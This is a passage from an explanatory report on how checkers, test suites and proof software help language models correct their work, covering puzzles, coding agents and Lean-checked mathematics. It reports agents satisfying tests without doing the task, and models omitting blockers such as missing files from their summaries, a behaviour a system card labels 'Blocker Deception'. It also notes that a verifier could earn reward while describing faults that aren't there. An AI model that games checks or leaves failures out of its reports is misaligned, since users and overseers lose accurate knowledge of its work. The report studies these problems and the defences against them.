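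In Wu and colleagues' *CyberCorrect*, the model estimates its own errors, and the loop stops when that estimate stops changing. The loop can therefore end on a wrong answer that the model has rated as correct. The exact checker in the exact-length experiment prevents this by measuring the error correctly, but the model still has to make the right change.

### Failed runs often repeat an earlier draft

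In many failed runs of the 19-model experiment, the model resubmitted a draft that the program had already rejected. Jiang, Liu and colleagues counted only exact copies and found at least one in 85% of the failed exact-length runs, 79% of the failed lexical runs and 90% of the failed compositional runs. About half or more of the failed runs of each kind ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the model had a correct list of the draft's errors each time.

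Among exact-length runs still unfinished after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for the size of the remaining error. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since the model may both repeat itself and fail because it can't solve the case. But earlier drafts in the dialogue might lead a model to copy them, and a harness can test this by deleting those drafts.

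In 83 runs by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B that had begun to repeat, the researchers removed everything earlier except the task, the current draft and the violation list. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

In other models and tasks, deleting the earlier dialogue sometimes made repetition more common, partly because of the set-up. If a model repeats its draft at the first revision, deleting the dialogue recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and the model usually gives the same response again. Success hardly changed in most of these comparisons.

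More rounds helped few runs either. When the researchers continued 144 selected failures up to revision 32, 12 succeeded, 10 of them Llama's, and 19 ran out of context. Wu and colleagues' system returns to the best earlier draft when it detects oscillation. That would have helped in few of the exact-length failures by hosted models such as Qwen3.7 Plus, because in 90% of them the final draft's word count was at least as close to the target as any earlier draft's. When a harness detects a repeated draft, changing the model would probably help more than changing the dialogue.

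### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

An older set of experiments compared different amounts of feedback with resampling. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24.
- Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network so that no two connected points match.
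- Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning task with the actions renamed, so that the words give no hints.

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each problem. In one version, it criticized its own answers. In the others, a program checked them and either reported only that an answer was wrong or also identified the first error. With resampling, GPT-4 answered the same question afresh each time until the program accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

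| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, largely because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In Blocksworld, where self-checking helped, it rejected only 15% of correct plans. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging raised its accuracy as a Game of 24 checker from 87% to 99%. The self-checking loop then solved 32% of those problems, still fewer than when the program did the checking.

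Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mostly from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Their results support this for three of the tasks, where 25 fresh attempts scored higher than any kind of feedback. Those 25 attempts can also use less compute than 15 rounds of revision, because the model doesn't have to re-read a growing dialogue. But the conclusion doesn't fit Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts. Feedback that a certain move is impossible shows the model where its plan fails, whereas learning that an expression equals 17 gives it little help in reaching 24.

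One Game of 24 run also shows how a reliable program can reject a correct answer. GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, and a simple solution was 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. Its third reply contained a different correct answer, (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but began with a remark about division by zero. The program could not read the reply as an expression, so it reported that the expression was malformed, without indicating that the arithmetic was correct. GPT-4 then dropped the final 1, which made the answer wrong, and gave three more wrong answers before it solved the problem.

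These scores are now out of date. In Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues' *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems at the first attempt, compared with 35% for GPT-4. Those problems had at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 45 problems with up to 477 blocks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of them.

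The finding that feedback adds little to resampling has not held up well for newer models either. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), models wrote programs to find formulas for approximating derivatives on a grid. An external checker accepted 55.0% of the programs when the models could see detailed measurements of earlier attempts, compared with 16.7% when they had no record of those attempts.

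In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove whether two programs are equivalent. Revising with a checker's diagnostics raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Claude Opus. The baseline was a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries rather than the diagnostics.

### Critiques written with the right answer in hand

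When a checker lists violations but not how to fix them, a model may fail because it needs more guidance. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models much more help. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer and any worked solution to write a critique. A filter hid the final answer if the critique gave it away. The solving model then retried the question, up to ten times.

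The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Their scores improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that on AIME competition problems, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points lower than they would have if they had used all the feedback. On GPQA, the graduate science questions, the gap was three to eight points.

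With detailed critiques, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. The difference is eight problems out of 30, so its size is uncertain, but the Llama models also gained from detailed critiques on the other tasks. The content of feedback mattered more here than it had for GPT-4 on most of the puzzles.

To find out why errors remained, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that the two Claude models left unsolved on four of the benchmarks. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to the models failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong, although trying the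 others would eventually have worked.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, but in some cases the model may be unable to do the task. One task required models to apply the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary-looking numbers, and no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds. A model that can't carry out a step will fail even if it accepts the criticism. The researchers found no link between persistent errors and the model's initial confidence, the number of reasoning steps or the familiarity of the subject. Models also got stuck on different questions, which suggests that a second model could solve some questions that the first could not.

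Another attempted remedy combined feedback with resampling. The model generated 25 answers with more randomness than usual, and the harness discarded any final answer that had already failed. Scores rose but remained below the estimated maximum.

### Rejecting bad work and producing good work

A harness can guarantee that everything it releases has passed an exact check, but not that it will have anything to release. Researchers in automated planning call a method sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Corrêa and colleagues made their use of language models sound by checking every plan with a program called VAL and discarding the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program, but produced no valid plan for the other 115.

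The guarantee also covers only what the program checks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues later applied stricter conditions to the exact-length results. Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate fell only from 88% to 85% when the text also had to keep all the applicable names and other entities. It fell to 42% when an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences also could not rise. Much of that drop may be noise, since an increase of any size counted as a failure, but the original check would not have detected a real increase in contradiction.

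Some tasks have no solution, and a program that checks plans can't show this by rejecting them one at a time. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems to make their goals impossible. The model o1-preview identified 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. A checker would reject all 54 plans, but it would also reject them if the goals were achievable and the model had made mistakes. An agent revising against that checker would keep trying until it ran out of budget.

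## Coding agents that work against test suites

Most software has no exact checker, so programmers and coding agents rely on the same partial checks. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language and usually identifies the faulty line. A crash produces an error message, often with a list of the function calls that led to it. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.

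Compiler errors, crash messages and failed tests help with different steps of correction. A compiler error shows the agent that something is wrong and roughly where. A failed test shows which input gave the wrong output, but the agent still has to find the faulty code, which may be several files away. Of these signals, only the tests relate to what the user wanted, so a harness often ends the run when every test in the program's test suite passes.

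### What a test suite leaves out

A test suite defines the goal through examples. One task in *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, was to write a function that returns part of a text and counts each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The project's programmers had written 26 tests for it. One checks that the first three characters of "hello" are "hel", and others use family emojis or Hindi words. Some use negative positions, which count from the end of the text. The written request didn't mention these, although a programmer could guess from similar functions that they should work.

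The agent's solution to this task has a flaw that such tests can't detect. The code includes a special case for an empty text, but an earlier line always adds one to the count, so the special case can never apply. Removing it wouldn't change the output, so no test that compares outputs will reveal it. Whoever maintains the code later will still have to work out why it is there.

Tests can also leave out requirements that are important to users. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote code that passed the functional tests on 82.1% of the tasks but passed both the functional and security tests on only 34.1%. Nearly six in ten of the working solutions therefore failed the security tests. The figures come from Endor Labs, which sells security software and could benefit from reporting a large gap. Some gap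 is still unsurprising, because a functional test can check that a login page admits the right user without checking whether it keeps out an attacker.

Tests can also reject correct code. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that such tests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to define what any valid solution must do.

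Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, points out that when an agent changes a program's behaviour and updates hundreds of tests to match, passing them all may show only that the tests agree with the code. Gibbs recommends keeping the checks and their expected results outside the control of the agent that writes the program. Agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task, which is another reason to keep some checks separate.

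### Retrying until the tests pass

Suppose half of an agent's attempts are correct, and the tests pass all of those along with 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are correct and pass, 10 are faulty and pass, and 40 fail, so 83% of the passing solutions are correct. If the agent makes a fresh attempt at each of the 40 failed tasks, the new attempts divide in the same proportions. Retrying therefore produces more passing solutions, but the share that are correct stays at 83% however many retries the harness allows.

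In general, if a share p of attempts are right and the tests let through a share m of the faulty ones, the share of passing solutions that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)·m)

The formula does not include the number of attempts. In the terms used earlier, m is one minus the catch rate, and the false alarm rate is zero. The table shows, for several values of p and m, the percentage of passing solutions that are right.

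| Attempts that are right | Tests let through 20% of faulty work | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 50% | 83.3 | 95.2 | 99.0 |
| 10% | 35.7 | 69.0 | 91.7 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |

With the weakest tests, nearly all passing solutions are right if the agent usually succeeds anyway, but only 36% are right on a harder task where one attempt in ten succeeds. A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by five in both cases, and on the harder task those odds start at only one to nine. A weak test is therefore most misleading on the hardest tasks, where a developer most needs it. For 90% of passing solutions to be right, the tests can let through about 11% of wrong solutions when half of all attempts are right, but only about 1.2% when one in ten is.

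Retrying also hides failures. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of 100 tasks right on any attempt, and its solutions are checked with the weakest tests again. After one attempt at each task, 10 solutions are right, 18 are faulty but pass, and 72 fail. If the agent can retry until a solution passes, up to ten attempts per task, about 34 tasks end with a right solution, 62 with a faulty one that passes, and four with none that passes. The user gains 24 right solutions and 44 faulty ones, and can't tell them apart from the test results.

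When tasks vary in difficulty, a solution that passes only after many attempts is less likely to be right, because solutions to the easy tasks tend to pass early. Suppose the agent writes a correct solution half the time on half of the tasks and one time in ten on the others. Then 68% of the solutions that pass on the first attempt are right, compared with 44% of those that first pass on the fifth. A harness that records the number of attempts can therefore direct a reviewer to the riskier solutions.

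This arithmetic assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. An agent that revises its earlier code can do better, since an error message may help it find the actual fault. It can also do worse if it fixes only the failing example and leaves the fault in place for other inputs. For instance, the faulty leap-year rule in the earlier invoice example would pass a test on a date in February 2028. Retrying against the same tests can't remove this kind of error, but adding a test that exposes it can.

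### How often maintainers would accept code that passes

In its *Research Update*, METR compared test results with a review of whether an AI agent's code was ready to merge into an open-source project's main code. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two large projects without seeing the tests. The tasks had taken human programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's solutions passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

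METR's staff then examined 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or data types. One also failed to do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that the four would take a person 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time the original programmers had needed for the whole task. The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

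Four submissions are too few to support a percentage, and the two projects had stricter standards than most software needs. Some faults were also easy to avoid. For instance, a program can check formatting, and the agent could have corrected the formatting if the harness had reported the result. METR used a basic agent and suggests that better instructions or tools might close part of the gap.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used real maintainers and more solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, and a solution succeeds if it passes hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions to 95 of the problems, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the code, and they recorded whether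 they would merge it and, if not, why.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treats 68% as the highest score a model could expect, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would receive an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 35 points lower than the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency.

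The adjustment assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human work affected AI-written work equally. That may be wrong, since a reviewer might recognise a change that the project had already merged. The 68% also shows that a maintainer's willingness to accept a change is not an exact standard. On average, the maintainers rated the human solutions as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of their rejections concerned small matters of judgement.

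Reviewers rejected some AI solutions because the code did not solve the problem or broke another part of the program, and others for poor quality, such as long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many solutions went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

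The tests seldom rejected solutions that maintainers would have merged. When maintainers examined failed solutions to 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one of the problems. However, people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests, and OpenAI still found some tests in it that do not match the task. METR also found that maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak because the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that were the best when released.

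None of the 15 submissions in the first comparison was ready to merge, while roughly half of the passing submissions in the second were. The first used much larger tasks, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the second. A larger change has more places for a fault that the tests miss. That fits the retry arithmetic, but the reviews also differed. In the second comparison, METR told the maintainers not to require new tests, while missing tests had counted against every passing submission in the first.

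In both comparisons, agents had one chance to submit, while human programmers usually revise after a maintainer comments. The comparisons therefore measure how well a test suite represents what maintainers want. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. With a maintainer's comments, an agent might fix many of these faults, but commenting takes maintainers' time, which is already scarce. Gibbs cites a working paper on more than 500,000 developers, which estimated that interactive coding agents raised the number of lines changed each week by 958%, while software releases rose by only 20%.

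### When a harness was worth its cost

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, Naresh Jain tested whether more feedback during the work would make agents more reliable. Jain founded Specmatic, which makes tools for testing how programs communicate, and expected a harness to improve results and save tokens.

The task was to build a service that helps an online shop's customers find products. The service had to check incoming requests, ask another service for product data, check the replies, and send the first product found to a message system. Every agent received a detailed description of what the service should do. Agents in the harness also received formal specifications of how the services communicate, worked examples, and tools for testing the service against the specifications and examples while they built it. Once an agent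 had finished, its service had to pass all 178 tests in a separate acceptance set. The harness had no access to the answers for those tests.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, with ten runs of each under both conditions.

| Model | Harness | Accepted runs | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.679 |
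| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | lower than with the harness |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.273 |

The harness did not measurably help GPT-6 Sol. It used over ten times as many tokens and nearly tripled the running time, from about seven minutes to 20. Two Claude models and a Gemini model also completed the task without help in exploratory runs. For GPT-6 Luna, the harness raised the number of accepted runs from three to ten. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, although with ten successes in ten runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 70%.

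This matches the accuracy formula, in which a check has no errors to catch if the model already succeeds. It also shows that a good check can waste resources even when it does no damage. A team would therefore benefit from measuring how often its chosen model fails before building a harness for it, and again when a new model arrives.

GPT-6 Luna in the harness was as reliable as GPT-6 Sol alone and cost a third less per run. The saving is only about 13 cents, so it would take many runs to make up for the time spent preparing the specifications and examples. A developer could instead rerun GPT-6 Luna without the harness until it succeeded. At three successes in ten, that would take about 3.3 runs for each accepted service, so it would be cheaper than using the harness only if a run cost less than about eight cents. The developer would also need the 178 acceptance tests to identify the successful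 run.

It is less clear how much of GPT-6 Luna's gain came from correcting mistakes. The harness combined what the software developer Birgitta Böckeler calls guides, which steer an agent before it acts, with sensors, which measure the result so that the agent can revise it. The unaided agents had neither the additional specifications nor the testing tools, so fuller instructions alone might have prevented some of the seven failures, as happened when Huang and colleagues put the missing requirement into Self-Refine's first prompt. A third group of runs, with the specifications and examples but no testing tools, could separate the two effects.

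The experiment also covers one small service with a detailed description, where programs could test the required behaviour. Accepted runs passed 178 tests, a much stricter condition than most code has to meet, but METR's results suggest that a maintainer might still have rejected some of them. On larger tasks, even the stronger model might fail often enough to make such a harness worthwhile. Anthropic's application builder, a later case, has a separate agent do the checking for this reason.

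### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of its work, which may be all a busy user reads. Suppose an agent has to change a setting in three files, but one is missing. It changes the other two, the tests pass, and it reports that the setting is up to date. Even if its code is correct, the user now believes something false about the program.

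*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports more omissions of this kind in the two models, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that their results were similar to the earlier model's on most of OpenAI's other tests of whether the models behave as intended. A newer model can therefore write better code but report on it less completely.

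OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, puts these results under the heading "Blocker Deception". The heading suggests intent, but a user who relies on the summary is misled whether the model concealed the obstacle or just left it out. An agent that tries to open a missing file receives an error message, unlike the models that re-checked their answers with no outside signal. The agent has the information but doesn't pass it on to the user, so a better test suite would not necessarily help.

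OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. This remedy is easy to apply, but it depends on the model following the instructions. The harness can report failures more dependably, because it runs the agent's commands and can record every result. A program could list the commands that failed and attach the list to the summary, whatever the agent had written. Gibbs similarly recommends giving human reviewers the requirements, the code, the check results and any unresolved questions together. A plain list of failures would raise many false alarms, since agents often run into errors and recover from most of them. A person or another model would still have to decide which errors had left part of the task undone.

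## Research mathematics checked in prose and by proof software

A mathematical proof is either valid or not, but mathematicians write most proofs in prose mixed with formulas, so someone has to judge whether each step follows from the ones before. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result.

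A language model can check a proof by reading it and reporting the gaps it finds. A person or a model can also translate the proof into code for proof software, which accepts it only if every step is complete.

### A loop for Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students in which graders mark the whole argument, not just the final answer. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Huang and Yang built a harness that gave existing models several rounds to correct their proofs, with no extra training:

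1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions warn that a right answer with a faulty argument counts as a failure.
2. The model reviews and improves the draft, which mainly gives it more time to think.
3. Acting as a verifier, the model goes through the solution step by step and lists the faults without fixing them.
4. The model reviews the list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The model rewrites the solution to deal with the remaining faults, and the harness returns to step 3.

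The harness accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times in a row and abandons one that still has serious faults after about ten rounds.

The verifier sorts faults into two kinds. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. The instructions give the example of inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0. After finding a critical error, the verifier skips every step that relies on it but still checks the independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks an adequate argument. The verifier assumes such a step is true and continues checking. The report therefore shows the writer which arguments to replace and which only need more detail.

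The same model plays every role and receives no outside information, so this is intrinsic self-correction. The harness solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that looked best, they earned only 32%, 21% and 38% of the marks, respectively. The harness therefore did much better than this form of resampling, but one run of it can call the model dozens of times, so the two methods may not have used equal compute. Six problems are also a small sample.

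### Training a verifier and checking its reports

Huang and Yang relied on instructions to make a model read critically, whereas *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a verifier model to do it. Human experts graded proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned a reward for matching their grades.

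The verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while describing a fault that wasn't there, which would lead the writer to repair the wrong step. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to read the verifier's reports and judge whether the faults were real and justified the grade. Adding its judgement to the verifier's reward raised the reports' average quality score from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate.

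DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Each answer contained a proof and the model's own assessment of it, and the reward was

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the assessment)

If the model writes a worthless proof, it scores 0 for calling the proof complete and 0.24 for accurately describing the fatal flaw. A complete proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the model does best if it finds the flaw and repairs it before answering. The proofs became harder to grade as they improved, and DeepSeek replaced human grading with a system that read each proof many times and then checked the faults those readings reported.

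With heavy computation, the system kept rewriting a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate readings or it had completed 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 this way on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. As with SCoRe, the training depended on work that people could grade.

### Why re-reading a proof can work

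To check a short answer such as "204", a checker usually has to solve the problem again, and models choosing among their own short answers often chose a wrong one. In a proof, a reader can re-derive each step separately. One confirmed gap is enough to reject the proof as written. The theorem may still be true, and the writer then knows which step to repair.

GPT-3.5 also wrote out its working for school word problems, but reviewing that working lowered its accuracy, so visible steps are not enough by themselves. The 2025 systems used much stronger models, required each criticism to identify a specific error and its location, and reviewed each proof many times.

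Repeated reading can make a mediocre verifier much more useful. Suppose one proof in ten is right, and each reading catches 60% of the faulty proofs but wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones. After one reading, only 20% of the accepted proofs are right. If a proof has to pass five readings, about 1% of the faulty proofs and 59% of the right ones get through, so 87% of the accepted proofs are right. This rule rejects many good proofs, but in a loop they can be revised and resubmitted, and the verifier reads them again in case the revision damaged them.

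This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. If a tenth of the faulty proofs contain an error that the model never notices, those proofs will pass any number of readings, and the share of accepted proofs that are right falls from 87% to 38%. Catching those errors requires a reader that misses different errors or a check that doesn't depend on reading.

### What proof software checks

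Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or an unreliable model wrote the proof. If a step changes a plus to a minus without justification, the kernel rejects the proof.

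Lean also rejects sound arguments that leave anything out. A human referee may accept "the other case is similar", but Lean requires a proof of that case. Translating a paper into Lean used to take experts so long that few tried it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that AI has now made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers this way, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. The model uses Lean's error messages to revise its translation, as a coding agent uses a compiler's.

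The kernel is a program and can contain bugs. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and links to two August 2026 reports on kernel faults. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so that a user can check a proof with all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude models wrote one of these and proved that it is consistent. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but not faults in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The developers made another version in the programming language Rust because the same fault is unlikely to occur in two different compilers.

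Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the first outside computer that tried to compile the code ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Until then, the outside reader had to rely on Anthropic's statement that the proof passed.

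### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chat service. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

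According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people worked with the model to turn its arguments for an earlier batch of ten results into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them. In the October release, by contrast, only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

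The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. The notice quoted by Retraction Watch describes the error but not who or what found it. A person or a model may have noticed it while reading, or an attempt to formalise the argument may have failed at that step.

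None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena, but this is very weak evidence that formal checking works. All three withdrawals came from one error, and 55% of the papers had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without code. The papers with code may also differ in subject. One of the withdrawn papers dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Lean's main library, Mathlib, still lacks some of the definitions needed to state that conjecture. The better reason to trust Lean here is that its kernel would not have accepted the faulty step.

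Seventeen corrected or withdrawn manuscripts out of 722 is also a poor estimate of the error rate, because few people could have read much of the collection in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up. Errors can spread because the papers build on each other. For example, the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions relies on two other new results from the collection. The problem asks whether there is a procedure that can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

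The release is weak evidence about self-correction. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not said whether the model produced each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or through repeated revision. The results show that the model can prove hard theorems, but not how many of its first drafts were wrong or how many of those it repaired.

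### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses a number system that includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

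Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be discovered when the proof failed. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalises a theorem about all networks with certain properties, but miscopies one property so that no network can have them all. The theorem is then true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and so would every additional kernel.

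A formal statement is harder to check the more new definitions it needs. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

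A successful proof can be evidence that the definitions in a theorem's statement are correct. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for these definitions is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But an overly broad definition would only make the theorem weaker, and the proof could still succeed.

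Lean code can also accompany a paper without covering its main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems with code. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

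Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that many of the necessary checks had still not been done, though it said there was no reason to expect them to fail. An expert in Lean can usually compare a short statement with the original problem quickly, which is much less work than refereeing the proof. But if the expert misses a mismatch, even a correct proof may not solve the original problem.

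### Whether the result is worth having

Mathematicians may learn very little from a proof even when it is valid and proves the right statement. One problem in the collection is whether the Partition Principle, a rule for comparing the sizes of sets, implies the axiom of choice. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, had long offered a bottle of whisky for a solution. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) found OpenAI's paper "unclear, muddled" and oddly organised, and declined to send the whisky. Karagila had looked at the paper only briefly and had not examined the Lean code, so the complaint is about the explanation and doesn't refute the result.

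In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways. On that view, much of the results' value depends on explanations that people can follow, and Lean doesn't assess explanations. Formalisation itself raises the same concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

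An agent can keep revising a proof until Lean accepts it. It needs comments from readers like Karagila to make the paper clearer or choose a more fruitful problem. These readers may disagree with one another, and they can't read 722 papers in a day.

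## Anthropic's application builder with a separate evaluator

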